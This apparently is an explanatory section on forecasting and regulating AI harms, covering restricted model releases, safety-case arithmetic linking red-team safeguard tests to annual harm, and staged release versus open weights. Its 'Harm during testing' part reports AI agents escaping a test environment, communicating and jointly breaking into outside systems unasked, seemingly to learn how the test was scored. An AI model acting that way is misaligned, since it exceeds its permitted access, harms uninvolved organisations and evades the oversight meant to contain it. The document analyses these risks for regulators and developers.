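Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to set fixed safety requirements for an AI model itself. Engineers can test a pump separately from the rest of a nuclear reactor, but a developer trains an AI model as a whole and can't explain most of what happens inside it. People use the same model for so many purposes that nobody can list every possible accident. AI systems also sometimes find ways around their developers' rules. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI that developers could prove safe. Until that research succeeds, regulators will find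 it easier to set fixed requirements for what surrounds a model, such as who can use it and where it runs during tests.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but didn't put it on general sale. It gave access to a small group of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so they could look for flaws in their own products, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports. Anthropic called the initiative Project Glasswing.

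Anthropic said that attackers could use Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws in software, and that software makers could use it to find the same flaws and fix them first. The main evidence was that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published such a document for a model it wasn't selling.

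Anthropic said it limited access because the software industry needed time to prepare. This judgement about what the system could do and how much time defenders needed was probably enough for the decision in April, even without an estimate of how many attacks would follow. Giving defenders early access was also the most robust policy in the invented comparison of three futures.

A decision to end the restriction would need better figures. Suppose the partners find 5,000 flaws and software makers release patches for 90% of them within six months, but 10% of devices still lack each patch. The number of open flaws on an average device falls by 81%, from 5,000 to 950. Attacks might fall by much less, because an attacker may need only one flaw.

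OpenAI took a different approach in September, when it began to release GPT-6 Astra. Many customers could use the model, but only a small group of testers received its most advanced cyber functions. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified the model's cyber ability as "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. The risk was again that an attacker would use the model to break into computer systems, and the restriction was again based on a capability threshold rather than an estimate of damage.

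Virkkunen told reporters that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch. But a system that is dangerous in the hands of anonymous users can still be useful to a company that maintains a web browser. If regulators treated any warning as a reason to forbid all access, developers would also have less reason to publish warnings.

The two restrictions require different forecasts. With Mythos, the main questions were what a few known organisations would do with the model and whether somebody might steal it. Astra's wider release also depended on whether the safeguards would keep ordinary customers away from the restricted functions. A developer can test safeguards, but it then has to estimate from the results how much harm they would prevent.

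### From a safeguard test to annual harm

Joshua Clymer and co-authors published an example of this calculation in 2025 as part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Their safety case combines evidence about threats with evidence about how well safeguards work to estimate expected annual harm.

In a hypothetical case, a system without safeguards would add $50m a year to the damage from ransomware. The developer hires specialists to act as attackers, and they need an average of 40 hours to get the help that the safeguards are meant to block. Experts estimate that only 20% of real attackers would persist that long. If the others gain nothing from the system, the expected marginal harm falls to $10m a year.

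| Average effort needed (invented) | Attackers who persist | Marginal harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100% | $50m |
| 5 hours | 70% | $35m |
| 20 hours | 50% | $25m |
| 40 hours | 20% | $10m |

With this table, a developer can convert a limit on harm into a standard for the safeguards. A $25m limit means the safeguards must take specialists at least 20 hours to break, on average. The developer can repeat the test after release, and if specialists later need only 5 hours, it has to improve the safeguards or restrict access. None of the reasons given for the Mythos and Astra restrictions connected a test to an amount of harm in this way.

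The second column is the weakest part because experts would have to guess what attackers would do, much as Righetti had to guess how long would-be bioterrorists would keep trying. Also, if one attacker gets past the safeguards and tells the others how, they don't each need 40 hours, and the harm could return to almost $50m at once. A developer would have to watch for attackers sharing methods instead of relying on the average effort in a test.

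Safety cases, like long pathways, become fragile when they depend on many separate claims. A developer that is 95% sure of each of ten independent claims should be only about 60% sure of the whole argument. Touzet and colleagues point out that a developer therefore needs very high confidence in every part. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases rather than be replaced by them, because a safety case isn't meant to search for every pathway to harm.

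### Harm during testing

Two disclosures in July 2026 showed that an AI system can cause harm without a customer or a criminal being involved. OpenAI found that agents in one of its cyber tests had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its AI had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

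METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the OpenAI case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on the company, though nobody had asked them to. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

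The published misuse models did not account for the July incidents, in which outsiders needed protection from the model itself. The basic formula starts with the number of malicious actors, so the expected harm is zero if there are none. SaferAI's scenarios, Righetti's model of epidemics and GovAI's model of worms all begin with a human attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute explicitly excludes accidental harm from its guidance, and it advises developers to protect a model from intruders.

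The developer needs a separate model of accidents that starts with the test. Adding a pathway for accidents to the model of release wouldn't have solved the problem, because damage from a test has already happened by the time the developer decides on release, so it cancels out of the marginal risk. Scientists who studied altered flu viruses similarly had to consider accidents in their own laboratories.

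If a developer carries out 200,000 test runs a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching a real organisation's computers, it should expect two such incidents a year, with about an 86% chance of at least one. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which would make a joint escape by 700 agents seem practically impossible. But the agents at OpenAI could communicate, and if one found a way out, the others could use it. Modellers would have to treat such an escape as a common-cause failure, like the cable fire at Browns Ferry.

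The EU code is broader than the misuse models. It requires every signatory to assess the risk of losing control over an AI system, and it applies the test of acceptable risk to development as well as release. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing unless a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

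If the official is right, the rules begin to apply only once containment has failed. That may be enough to punish a careless developer, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks the test environment beforehand. The Commission also depends on companies to tell it about incidents. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

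The kind of fixed requirement that Touzet and colleagues favour would suit this problem well. Before a dangerous test, an independent inspector could try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, and the developer could start only if the inspector failed. Nobody would have to estimate what goals the agents might have or how likely they were to escape. The inspector could miss a route, so the developer would still need to monitor the test and be able to stop it quickly.

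### Limited release as a check on the forecast

A developer can also limit a release to learn from it. The EU code lists options such as giving access only to vetted users, expanding access gradually as monitoring results come in, or holding back the weights at first. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise suggests hosting the model on the developer's own servers first. The developer can then see what people ask for, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if the forecast is wrong.

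Like the staged release of GPT-2, a limited release is most informative about effects that show up early. Within a few weeks, a developer could learn how often users attempt something forbidden and how many flaws defenders have fixed. But if 50 vetted organisations use a model for a year without misusing it, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 6% a year, and anonymous users might behave quite differently.

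Limiting access to a model also makes its effect on losses harder to detect. In the invented ransomware example, criminals make 20 successful attacks a year without AI and 45 with it, or 5 and 11.25 in three months. If a limited release gives only a tenth of the criminal groups access, the expected number in three months is 5.6, which nobody could tell apart from 5. The developer would therefore have to rely on its own records of how people use the model, which can show an attempted attack even when no victim reports one.

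Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses those records and the ability to withdraw the model. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of adding $50m a year to the damage and an 80% chance of reducing it by $4m a year, over five years. If the system is harmful, the developer finds out after six months and can then switch it off, but only on its own servers.

| Invented case | Developer's own servers | Published weights |
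|---|---|---|
| Harmful (20% chance) | +$25m | +$250m |
| Helpful (80% chance) | −$20m | −$20m |
| Average change in damage | −$11m | +$34m |

The forecast is the same in both columns, but it supports release on the developer's servers and counts against publishing the weights. Release on the developer's servers reduces average damage if the chance that the system is harmful is below about 44%, while publishing the weights does so only if that chance is below about 7%. A developer that publishes weights therefore needs much more confidence in its forecast, and it has fewer ways to correct a mistake.

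The example leaves out some advantages of open weights, such as the freedom to adapt or study a model without the developer's permission. It also assumes that monitoring would detect the harm in six months. If detection took the full five years, the two columns would be the same. The difference would also shrink if someone else released an equally capable model soon afterwards, since attackers could use that one.

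The Commission's power to recall a model has the same weakness. It could order a developer to switch off a model on its own servers or to stop offering the weights for download, but thousands of people might already have copies. To prevent harm from an open model, the Commission would have to act before publication, when it would have test results and a forecast but no record of how people used the model.
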